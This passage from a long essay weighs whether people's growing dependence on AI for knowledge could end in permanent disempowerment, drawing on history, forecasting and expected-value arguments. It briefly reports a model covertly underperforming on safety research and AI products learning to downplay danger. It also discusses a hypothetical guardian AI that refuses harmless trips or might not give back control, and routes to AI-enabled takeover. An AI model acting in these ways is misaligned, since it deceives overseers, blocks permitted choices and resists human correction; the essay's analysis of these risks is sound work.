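People could lose influence without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have less and less say but may be richer than ever, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have used modern technology to produce more elaborate art and share their knowledge more widely but remain marginal within the states around them.

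Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one, because influence between institutions can work in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to shape both laws and public attitudes for decades. Attempts at correction can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income, people may live comfortably, but they will depend on the government's payments. This gives the government more power over them while it has less reason to listen to them, because it no longer needs their taxes.

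Aligning each AI system, meaning making it do what the people or organisation it works for want, would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. A company's AI could lobby for the company and a ministry's AI could cut the ministry's costs without either disobeying anyone. In an arms race, two governments' AI advisers could each truthfully report that their own country would lose by slowing down alone. Better advisers might also find a treaty that both sides could trust, but nobody knows whether bargaining becomes easier or harder when every party has a highly skilled negotiator.

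People could lose their influence without losing any knowledge. A translator who is as good as ever still loses her bargaining power once nobody pays for translations. But dependence on AI makes this loss of influence harder to notice and reverse. Dependence may also begin before AI can do the work, through what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". Students avoid a profession, and employers stop training people for it, when they expect AI to take it over. The shortage of trained people then gives employers another reason to use AI.

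### A guardian with good intentions

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their lives even to an AI that acted in their best interests. Krook imagines an AI that makes better decisions than people do about work, love and money. Refusing its advice would mean living a worse life, so people would follow it more and more, and gradually lose the ability to decide for themselves.

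Krook's example of how this might begin is the self-driving car. An analysis of insurance claims found that Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers. If such a car had orders to prevent all harm, Krook suggests, it might refuse to take you to your best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. He compares life under such care to a conservatorship, in which a court puts someone else in charge of a person's affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, with her father in control of her money, work and daily schedule.

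Krook holds that nothing can compensate for the loss of autonomy, so he would count this future as an existential catastrophe even if everyone in it were healthy and content. Under Greaves's definition, with the threshold at 50 percent, a complete and permanent loss of autonomy would qualify only if it destroyed more than half of the value that extinction would destroy. Many people would put the loss below half for a world without disease or poverty.

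Krook also gives little reason to think the loss would be permanent. He first describes the decline of autonomy as "irrevocable", but later says only that it may take people a long time to regain their skills. Spears regained her freedom because she asked for it and a court had the power to end the arrangement. People under AI care would need a similar way to end it. An AI that served their interests might well let them take back control when they asked, and it would be hard to call an AI benevolent if it refused.

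### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of Kulveit and colleagues' story either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. If AI does all the work but earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI does earn wages, people can tax them. It also argues that people with money will still determine what culture sells, and that those who let AI exploit them will visibly do badly, which gives others a reason to live differently.

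The critic finds it especially hard to see how national leaders and the heads of AI companies would lose power. There are few of them, so they could coordinate fairly easily, and truthful AI advisers would warn them of what was coming. Handing decisions to aligned AI may also be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that owning something on paper is not the same as controlling it. The British government still collects taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how it spends them. Ownership of capital also depends on a state that enforces property rights, and someone who lives entirely on investments has more to lose from confiscation than someone who can go back to work. They also ask whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it served the institution, officials might end up just approving its decisions, and if it served the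 president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship.

The royal example also partly supports the critic, because people with power usually notice when someone is taking it from them, and many of them fight. English kings noticed. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne after he tried to rule against Parliament's wishes.

The critic gives a strong reason to doubt that every human would lose power, but a weaker reason to doubt that the outcome would be existential. A small group that controlled the AI, the police and the food supply could be as hard to remove as the world dictatorship that Greaves counts as an existential catastrophe. Everyone outside the group would be disempowered whether or not its members kept their own power.

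The critic also expects people to deal with these problems as they appear, since a gradual change leaves time to study it and respond with AI's help. This depends on people being able to see what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process could "subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". The critic describes one way this could happen when trying to make the strongest version of their case. Many companies compete to sell AI, and customers come to prefer products that play down the long-term danger. Those who want the truth also tend to use AI less, so they lose wealth and influence. By the time the evidence is overwhelming, most people get their view of the danger from AI systems that have learned not to upset them.

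Dependence on AI for knowledge matters most to the argument here. If enough people can still check such claims, a gradual loss of influence gives them time to react. If they can't, the slowness mainly makes the loss easier to miss. The step that still needs the most support is the one from control being hard to regain to it being impossible to regain. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that handing over decisions erodes people's abilities, which then makes it impossible for them to challenge the system. But people with weakened abilities can still strike, vote or ask someone more capable for help, so something else would have to make a challenge impossible.

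### Mishandling another disaster

In the third way, dependence is only a risk factor, and a pandemic, a war or a misaligned AI does the permanent damage.

In early 2020, doctors in many countries were giving COVID-19 patients the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, with little evidence that it worked. In June, a large British trial called RECOVERY found that the drug did not help patients in hospital, but that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. A country that no longer had people with the judgement to design such a trial and trust its results might have kept using the wrong drug.

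In a nuclear crisis, there may be only minutes to spot a mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He could question the warning because he knew something about both nuclear strategy and the system. If two hostile governments relied on similar AI systems with the same blind spot, there might be no one in Petrov's position on either side who could recognize a false alarm.

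The doubtful step in this argument is the claim that dependence makes people handle disasters worse overall. AI may also help them design vaccines or detect an outbreak early. Suppose, with invented figures, that a terrible pandemic has a 10 percent chance of happening this century, and a 2 percent chance of doing permanent damage if it happens. The overall chance of permanent damage is then 0.2 percent. If dependence raises the 2 percent to 3, the overall chance rises to 0.3 percent. But if AI also halves the chance of the pandemic, the overall chance falls to 0.15 percent, which is lower than it was before people depended on AI.

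This defence works less well against misaligned AI, because the tool that people would use to investigate the danger might be part of it. In a mild example, OpenAI found that one of its models covertly did worse on some safety research. A government that relied on such a model to judge whether its AI systems were safe would need people, or at least very different tools, to check the answer. Dependence probably adds more to this risk than to any other, although any permanent damage would come from what the misaligned AI did next.

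### How people have lost and regained knowledge

In most historical cases of lost knowledge, people eventually recovered. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, Greeks stopped writing for roughly four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

The history of scurvy is closer to the worry about AI. The British navy began to issue lemon juice to its sailors in 1795, and the disease almost disappeared from its ships. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Few people noticed the difference, because steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop. When polar explorers later fell ill despite taking lime juice, many doctors concluded that it had never been a reliable cure and blamed tainted meat instead. Researchers worked out the real cause only after two Norwegians produced scurvy in guinea pigs in 1907,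 and by the early 1930s chemists had identified vitamin C. The old naval records still existed, but steamships had hidden the fact that people no longer understood the cure.

The best-known case of a much longer loss is Tasmania, and researchers dispute it. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools and catching fish with scales, although their ancestors had done both. In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had been too small to maintain its more difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but a few do better through luck or insight. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

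β × (0.577 + ln N) − α

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much copies vary. A larger population contains more lucky learners. Skill improves only if N is greater than exp(α/β − 0.577). For a difficult craft with an α/β of 9, this means about 4,550 people, whereas an easier one with an α/β of 7 needs only about 620. Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants, so they could have lost the difficult craft and kept the easier one.

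The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that hunter-gatherers tend to make simpler tools where finding food is less risky, so Tasmanians may have had the tools they needed. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that neither archaeology nor studies of living peoples support a general link between population size and cultural complexity. Tasmanians may also have given up fish because they had better food, such as seals and shellfish. The Tasmanian case is therefore weak evidence that small groups lose valuable knowledge.

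If Henrich's mechanism is real, though, it could operate even in a world of eight billion people. Only people who still learn a skill count towards N, and widespread use of AI could leave very few of them. Books and recorded lectures help by making skills easier to copy, which reduces α. Henrich's account also suggests that the loss could last so long because the sea kept out mainlanders who might have reintroduced the old techniques. The Greeks could borrow an alphabet from their neighbours, but if the whole world lost a skill, there would be no neighbours to learn it from.

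But a society can survive losing a skill. Tasmanians lived with their simpler tools for thousands of years. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that survivors of even an extreme collapse would probably rebuild industrial civilisation. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would start with crops that earlier farmers had bred, as well as libraries and machines to take apart. One of his main worries is that people have burned much of the easily reached coal, which might make a second industrial revolution harder.

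After decades of dependence on AI, survivors would start with fewer practical skills than the survivors in MacAskill's scenario. That could delay recovery by generations and cause many deaths, but even a delay of several centuries would not be permanent.

### What could prevent relearning

Survivors might have no records they could learn from. Much knowledge is now stored mainly in digital form, and an AI model is useless without a computer powerful enough to run it. Some new records, such as a computer-checked proof that runs to millions of lines, would also be of little use to an unaided reader. But libraries on every inhabited continent hold printed textbooks of medicine, farming and engineering, and anything that destroyed all those books would probably be an existential catastrophe by itself.

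A lack of teachers is more likely, and it can slow recovery even where records survive. In the 2000s, the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it was gone. Production took years to restart and cost tens of millions of dollars more than planned. Through experiments, engineers eventually discovered that the original process had worked only because of an impurity in one ingredient, whose importance the first makers had not known.

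People may also choose not to learn a profession because they expect AI to do the work. This anticipatory disinvestment could leave the profession without recruits for as long as AI does the job well. Some people would still learn for pleasure, as many do with chess almost thirty years after a computer first beat the world champion in a match, but fewer may want to learn sewage treatment that way. If AI then fails, the incentive to learn returns immediately, because people who can restore the water supply will be in great demand.

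These three obstacles rarely occur together. While AI works, people have an excellent tutor but little reason to use it, and when an outage makes learning urgent, they may lack a teacher. Each obstacle alone can cause a long and harmful delay, but none seems able to prevent recovery permanently.

The remaining obstacle is a lack of power, and it could last much longer. People may want to relearn something and have the books and teachers they need, but someone or something may be able to stop them. Before the American Civil War, several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Many learned in secret, but it took a war to end those laws. A worldwide regime with AI surveillance would leave far fewer chances to learn in secret, and there would be no outside army to defeat it.

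*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Most of what people call disempowerment would not meet the second condition. A parliament that follows AI advice on every bill has little real influence, but it can still regain control of its decisions if it can dismiss the adviser and find another. The parliament would meet the second condition if the AI, or the people who controlled it, could ignore the dismissal.

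### Which losses could last for good

A collapse after a long decline would most likely be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. It could kill a large share of humanity, especially if AI failed after people had lost the skills to grow and distribute food without it. But the collapse would also destroy much of the machinery that might control people, and give the survivors strong reasons to learn. It would become existential only if something else prevented recovery, such as the survivors being too few and scattered, or a lack of fuel to rebuild industry.

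Lost influence is the strongest candidate for a permanent loss, because it depends on AI continuing to work, and an AI system doesn't grow old. Those who control the system could also use it to detect opposition before it became organised. Human dictatorships, by contrast, have always faced the death of their leaders and the possible disloyalty of their soldiers. The loss could be permanent whether AI systems hold power themselves or a few people hold it through them. Rule by Krook's benevolent guardian would be an existential catastrophe only if the guardian refused to give control back, and only on the view that autonomy makes up most of what is valuable in human life.

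In both of the stronger cases, forgetting would make the loss permanent only if someone also had the power to prevent a recovery. Ignorance can help them get that power, because people who can't check what an AI tells them may give up control without realising it. Dependence could also contribute indirectly to an existential catastrophe that begins with a war, a pandemic or a misaligned AI.

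## What "remote" means, and the case that the danger is remote

Many critics call the danger remote because forgetting alone would probably not ruin humanity for good. They may mean that the catastrophe is improbable, that it is far in the future, or that many steps separate it from today's chatbots. Each claim needs its own evidence and has different consequences for how much priority the danger should get.

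### Improbable, distant or many steps away

An event can be remote because it is improbable, far in the future, or the result of a long chain of steps, and being remote in one of these ways doesn't make it remote in the others. An asteroid as large as the one that wiped out the dinosaurs hits Earth about once in a hundred million years, so a strike this century is extremely improbable, but it could come next year and would do its damage directly. Smoking kills about half of lifelong smokers, usually decades after their first cigarette, so the harm is distant but likely. Tomorrow's bread depends on a farmer, a miller, a baker and a lorry driver all doing their jobs, yet it will almost certainly be in the shop by breakfast.

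When two dangers are equally bad, low probability is a good reason to give the less likely one lower priority, but it is not a sufficient reason when the less likely one is much worse.

Distance in time gives people longer to prepare for a harm, but it doesn't make the harm smaller, unless one thinks that harm to future people counts for less. And the last chance to prevent a harm may come long before the harm itself. People who stop smoking before they are forty avoid about nine-tenths of the extra risk of death, while those who wait for symptoms avoid much less. With dependence on AI, that chance might end when the last people able to teach a skill retire, years before anyone urgently needs the skill.

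The number of steps matters mainly because each one may fail to happen. A long chain also makes it harder to say who is responsible or whether a particular measure helped, but it offers more places to intervene.

The routes from dependence to catastrophe aren't all equally remote in these ways. A country could mishandle a pandemic within a few years of losing its capable epidemiologists, with few steps in between. Permanent rule by whoever controls the AI would probably take much longer and require many more steps.

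### Multiplying the steps

One can argue that the catastrophe is improbable by multiplying probabilities. The argument from dependence to catastrophe has five premises and fails if any of them is false. If each has a 50 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. At 80 percent each, the chance is about 33 percent, and at 20 percent it is about 0.03 percent. Two people can therefore reach estimates about a thousand times apart without either being certain about any premise.

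The premises are not equally doubtful, however. To use invented figures, someone might give a probability of 95 percent to growing dependence, 70 percent to the erosion of ability, and 40 percent to the erosion not correcting itself. The probability that all three hold is then 27 percent. If she gives 20 percent to a catastrophe following and 5 percent to its being permanent, her total is 0.27 percent. If she gives 40 and 20 percent instead, it is 2.1 percent. Proving the first three premises beyond doubt would raise either total less than fourfold, so most of the disagreement about probability has to come from the last two.

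A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. Society could become fragile, people could lose their influence, or they could mishandle some other disaster. If these three chains were independent and each had a 3 percent chance, the total would be about 9 percent. But they share their first three premises. If every premise has a 50 percent chance, the three shared ones have a 12.5 percent chance of all being true, and the total is about 7 percent. Adding more routes that depend on the same three premises could not raise the total above 12.5 percent.

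Multiplication goes badly wrong when people forget that the steps are connected. Suppose we don't know which of two kinds of society we live in. In one, schools, employers and governments neglect slow problems, and each of the five premises has a 90 percent chance of being true. In the other they deal with such problems early, and each has a 10 percent chance. If both kinds are equally likely, every premise taken by itself has a 50 percent chance. But the chance that all five are true is

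0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30 percent

This is almost ten times the 3 percent we get by ignoring the connection. If the first premise is true, we probably live in the neglectful society, so the second premise has an 82 percent chance of being true.

The forecaster Nate Silver may have made this mistake in August 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him a 50 percent chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won, which doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since things with a 2 percent chance do happen. But a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his odds at the fourth should be better than even.

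The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice, since anyone can split each of the five premises into two. If a premise has a 50 percent chance, each half should get about 71 percent. Someone who gives each half 50 percent out of habit gets about 0.1 percent for all ten together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

People also make the opposite mistake. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Other forecasters judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave it a higher probability, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The extra detail made the story easier to imagine. Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, with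 its blackouts on three continents, may persuade readers in the same way. That exact sequence is far less likely than a collapse caused by accumulated damage of any kind.

### Earlier false alarms

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns against writing through a story about King Thamus, who objects that people will rely on marks outside themselves. Critics often compare warnings about AI to this one. Kallel and El Louadi say that the printing press, the telephone and the internet aroused the same fear, and argue that so many false alarms should make us less confident in the next warning.

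How much lower depends on how long the run is. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that the next alarm is true as 1/(n + 2), after n false ones and no true one. With writing, print, the telephone, the calculator and the internet, n is 5 and the chance is 1 in 7. That is a reason for doubt, but it hardly makes the alarm negligible. (These alarms were also about declining minds, not the end of civilisation, so the figure applies only to the earlier premises.)

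The list also leaves out alarms that proved right. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that people who supervise automatic equipment lose the skills they need when it fails. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Bainbridge was right about the loss of skill, but automation has still made flying much safer overall.

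Even the verdict on writing is less certain than it looks. Plato made the complaint in writing, and the people who have judged it since have been literate. *Automation and Loss of Knowledge*, an essay in the journal electronic book review, points out that nobody can definitely establish whether memory and thinking improved. Thamus was probably right that people would memorise less, since few can now recite a long epic, but the loss did little harm because the books remained. If a new tool had ruined a society, there would also have been fewer people left to write about it, although neighbours or archaeologists might still have noticed.

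The best reason to treat AI differently is that it can draw conclusions as well as store or calculate the information behind them. Kallel and El Louadi, who are otherwise sceptical of the alarm, accept that this may set it apart from earlier tools. People have always left some judgements to others, as patients do with doctors, but in those cases someone in the society still has the skill.

Experiments give some support to the distinction. Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies of calculators in schools found no sign that they had held back pupils' mathematical skills, even when pupils were tested without them. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the ordinary chatbot harmed students' later unaided work, though the version that gave hints did not. The harm may therefore depend less on the machine than on whether it leaves people anything to work out. Past alarms are a fair reason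 to doubt that AI will cause general mental decline, but a weak reason to doubt that it will do harm where people take finished answers.

### Whether societies would notice in time

If a skill becomes scarce, employers can pay more for it, schools can teach it again, and professions can require it. In 2013, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The organizers of STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, reacted even faster by requiring authors to explain their papers.

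But a plane crash is sudden and public, and investigators can read the flight recorder. A doctor who misses a bowel growth may never find out, because the patient falls ill years later and sees another doctor. Suppose careers last forty years and, from now on, no new doctor learns a certain skill. After five years, seven in eight doctors would still have it, and a survey would show little decline. After twenty years, half would still have it, but many of the best teachers would have retired.

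The cost can also fall on people who had no part in the decision. A hospital that makes its trainees practise without AI pays for their slower work, but a rival can hire them once they are skilled. Each hospital therefore has a reason to leave the training to the others.

Antibiotics are a useful comparison. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Doctors have understood the problem ever since, but a prescription may help the patient while the resistance it breeds harms other people later. Murray and colleagues estimated in The Lancet (2022) that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Societies adapted with new drugs and stricter rules. These were too little to prevent enormous harm, but that harm has not brought civilisation anywhere near collapse.

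Measuring a decline doesn't guarantee that anyone will reverse it either. Officials had results from an international survey of adult skills, yet the share of American adults it put at or below the lowest level of literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. The rise came too early for chatbots to have contributed much.

So adaptation is a poor defence against decline in one profession or country, but a much better one against a permanent loss everywhere. Such a loss would require nearly every country, school and employer to fail to adapt, including those that could profit from the others' mistakes.

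### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case that change will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Each stage can move only so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it.

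Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Radiology is another example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. The Mayo Clinic now employs 55 percent more of them, according to the British magazine Prospect. If medical students had taken Hinton's advice, there would now be a shortage of radiologists, so a false forecast of rapid change could itself have deprived society of some of its skill.

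This is mainly an argument that large effects are distant in time. It has less bearing on whether a catastrophe is improbable. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and give no probabilities. A person could accept their median and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent.

Their argument is also weaker for dependence than for jobs. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they explain that slow adoption limits the effect on the labour market but not the risk of misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. A student writing an essay or a doctor with a phone doesn't have to either. ChatGPT spread within a few years, while many of its users' schools and employers were still drafting rules for it.

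Slow change can still be deep. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell argues that new technologies spread slowly because they require profound social changes, which people fight over. If AI transformed medicine slowly, the profession would have longer to react, but the doctors who trained without AI would keep retiring in the meantime.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view seems to be that institutions can keep control if people reform them. They do not think society will be fine if left alone. They call the social effects of AI over the next three to five years "anyone's guess", and they recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, against both diffuse risks and disasters. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), their most recent statement, describes institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and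 resilience as the most neglected defence. They had already conceded in May that governments have done little to build resilience.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can put off preparing for dangers that are not yet immediate. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a rapid rise of superhuman AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared planning for a world beyond the coming decades to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. That is a fair reason not to plan in detail for machines nobody can describe, but it applies less well to dependence, which needs no unknown technology.

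The AI progress of 2026 is only partly relevant to this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because their view is about how quickly people put AI to use. On that reading, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence against their view, and they can also point out that a computer can check a proof. They see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers on AI, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

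Other tests of AI research have had similar results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's own figures are higher but uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

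Although no breakthrough can count against this view, evidence about use can, and the evidence from 2026 fits it less well. American physicians have taken up AI quickly, and mathematicians, who needed no new equipment or permission, began to rely on it within months. Adoption seems slow where an organisation has to rebuild its processes and fast where one person can hand some of their thinking to AI, and the second kind of adoption matters most for skill.

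### What experts estimate

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, including overreliance and the loss of human agency. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. In late 2025 the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 under two scenarios. In the first, organisations and governments would "continue their existing practices" without new measures against AI risks. In the second, they would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address these risks.

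The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if no new measures are taken. They put dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, at 21.5 percent, the concentration of power at 18.0 percent and false information at 12.8 percent. Even with new measures, they gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance, including overreliance and the loss of agency.

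These figures are less startling given how broadly catastrophe was defined, for example as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina would meet the financial threshold, and antibiotic resistance meets the death threshold every year. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, according to Saeri and colleagues. Neither set of estimates is for permanent loss.

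Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by average severity, which experts rated only for risks they knew well. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most from the whole list, overreliance ranked eighth, and about a fifth of the experts chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the rankings may differ because dangers outside a person's own field seem more striking, or because the severity scale missed something experts care about. The experts also judged healthcare highly vulnerable to overreliance and unsafe use.

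The low rank for severity is weak evidence that dependence is a minor danger, because the question covered only five years. If knowledge is lost as one generation of specialists replaces another, little of the loss would show by 2030. Similarly, a 1950 survey about deaths from smoking over the next five years would have missed most of the people smoking would eventually kill.

Surveys with longer horizons show how much the wording matters. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent. They asked other respondents, chosen at random, about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the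 broader one, so at least one median is wrong. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, as with the invasion of Poland.

Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI specialists gave a median probability of about 3 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, gave about 0.4 percent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Specialists know the subject better, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to become specialists. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and nobody knows how well their skill extends to forecasts for 2100.

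A published range can also hide such disagreement. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities, but this describes uncertainty about the experts' average estimate, and individual experts may have been much further apart. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the figures for separate risks as if they were unrelated, because one cause could produce several of the catastrophes at once. If the risks were independent, eighteen of them at 10 percent each would make at least one catastrophe 85 percent likely.

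The deeper difficulty is that nobody can check the answers. We can test a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on the days when she gives rain a 30 percent chance. We can't test these forecasts that way, because humanity has never permanently lost control of its institutions to AI. Suppose one expert puts the chance of that happening this century at 1 percent and another at 5. If the century passes without a catastrophe, the first will have given that outcome a 99 percent chance and the second 95. The result would favour the first by a ratio of only 1.04, which is almost no evidence.

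If the loss is slow, there may be no date on which a forecast about it can be checked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are never to regain it. An expert might be almost certain that human influence will shrink by 2050 and still give permanent loss only a 1 percent chance. Both would be honest answers to a question about "loss of human agency", but observers in 2050 could measure how much influence had shrunk far more easily than they could judge whether the loss was permanent.

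None of these surveys included a question about how likely dependence on AI for knowledge is to end in permanent loss. They show that some informed people take the broader danger from AI seriously, but they don't show whether dependence contributes a tenth of that danger or a thousandth. Anyone who has to set priorities must therefore work with a wide range of estimates. The two invented estimates above, 0.27 and 2.1 percent, are nearly eight times apart, although they differ only in the probabilities given to a catastrophe following and to its being permanent.

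## Weighing by expected value: small chances, large stakes and distant dates

An expert who can't decide whether a catastrophe has a 0.27 or a 2.1 percent chance of happening can still compare ways of spending money on it. The standard method is to compare their expected values, which are calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen compares a charity that is certain to save one person with one that has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. The second charity will probably save nobody, but it saves ten lives in expectation (0.01 × 1,000), so by this method it is the better choice.

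Many people would still choose the certain rescue. In *Expected Utility Maximization*, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian (2024) suggest that people underrate the risky option because nobody can really picture 1,000 deaths. They compare this option to a mostly empty city with one narrow skyscraper of 1,000 floors. The city contains more space than a low, wide one, but the skyscraper's upper floors are hidden in the clouds.

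### What one more dollar achieves

The largest problem isn't always the best place to spend the next dollar. Suppose one disease kills a million people a year and researchers have no promising treatment, while another kills 10,000 a year and a cheap vaccine would prevent half of those deaths. The first disease kills a hundred times as many people, but the money would do more good spent on the vaccine.

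Each extra dollar also tends to achieve less than the one before. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with invented figures in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. An engineered germ has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a network that monitors wastewater would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone cuts the risk by half a percentage point. Once a country has one, adding the other cuts the risk by only a quarter of a point.

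Measures against dependence on AI overlap in the same way. Training people to plan deliveries without AI adds little for a country with a year's food in storage, but might help a country with two weeks' food a great deal. So someone could, without contradiction, regard dependence as the greater danger and spend the next dollar on a present harm.

### A worked comparison

Suppose, using invented figures, that dependence on AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is then eight million. If a $100 million programme cut this chance by a hundredth, from 0.1 to 0.099 percent, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation.

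The alternative is to spend the same $100 million on bed nets against malaria. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent this way could save a life (Thorstad 2023, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*). At that price the money would save 20,000 people, which we can treat as certain for simplicity. The programme against dependence is then four times as good, but the bed nets are better if the catastrophe is ten times less likely or the programme is ten times less effective.

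| Chance of the catastrophe | Lives saved if the programme cuts it by 1/100 | Cut of 1/1,000 | Cut of 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 80,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 0.01 percent | 8,000 | 800 | 80 |
| 0.001 percent | 800 | 80 | 8 |

Bed nets do better in eight of the nine cases. To match them, the programme needs at least a 1 in 400,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether a real programme would reach that figure.

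If probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 percent seem equally credible, the right figure to use is their average, about 0.05 percent, rather than the lower estimate. If the programme cut that risk by a hundredth, it would save about 40,000 lives in expectation, twice as many as the bed nets. A high estimate can therefore decide the comparison even for someone who gives it only an even chance of being right.

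The programme could also do harm. If it worked by discouraging hospitals from using AI, it might delay the detection of an epidemic and cause more deaths than it prevented. Measures that maintain people's skills without taking away useful tools carry less of this risk.

Bed nets are also an unusually demanding comparison, because few programmes save lives so cheaply. Someone who thinks AI's present harms should come first has to compare the programme against dependence with work on those harms. Suppose $100 million spent on correcting diagnostic software that misses cancers would save 500 patients. The programme against dependence would do better in six of the nine cases in the table. But many present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, are hard to measure in lives. Expected value also leaves out a question of fairness, which is whether the victims of present harms have a special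 claim to help.

### Harms a century away

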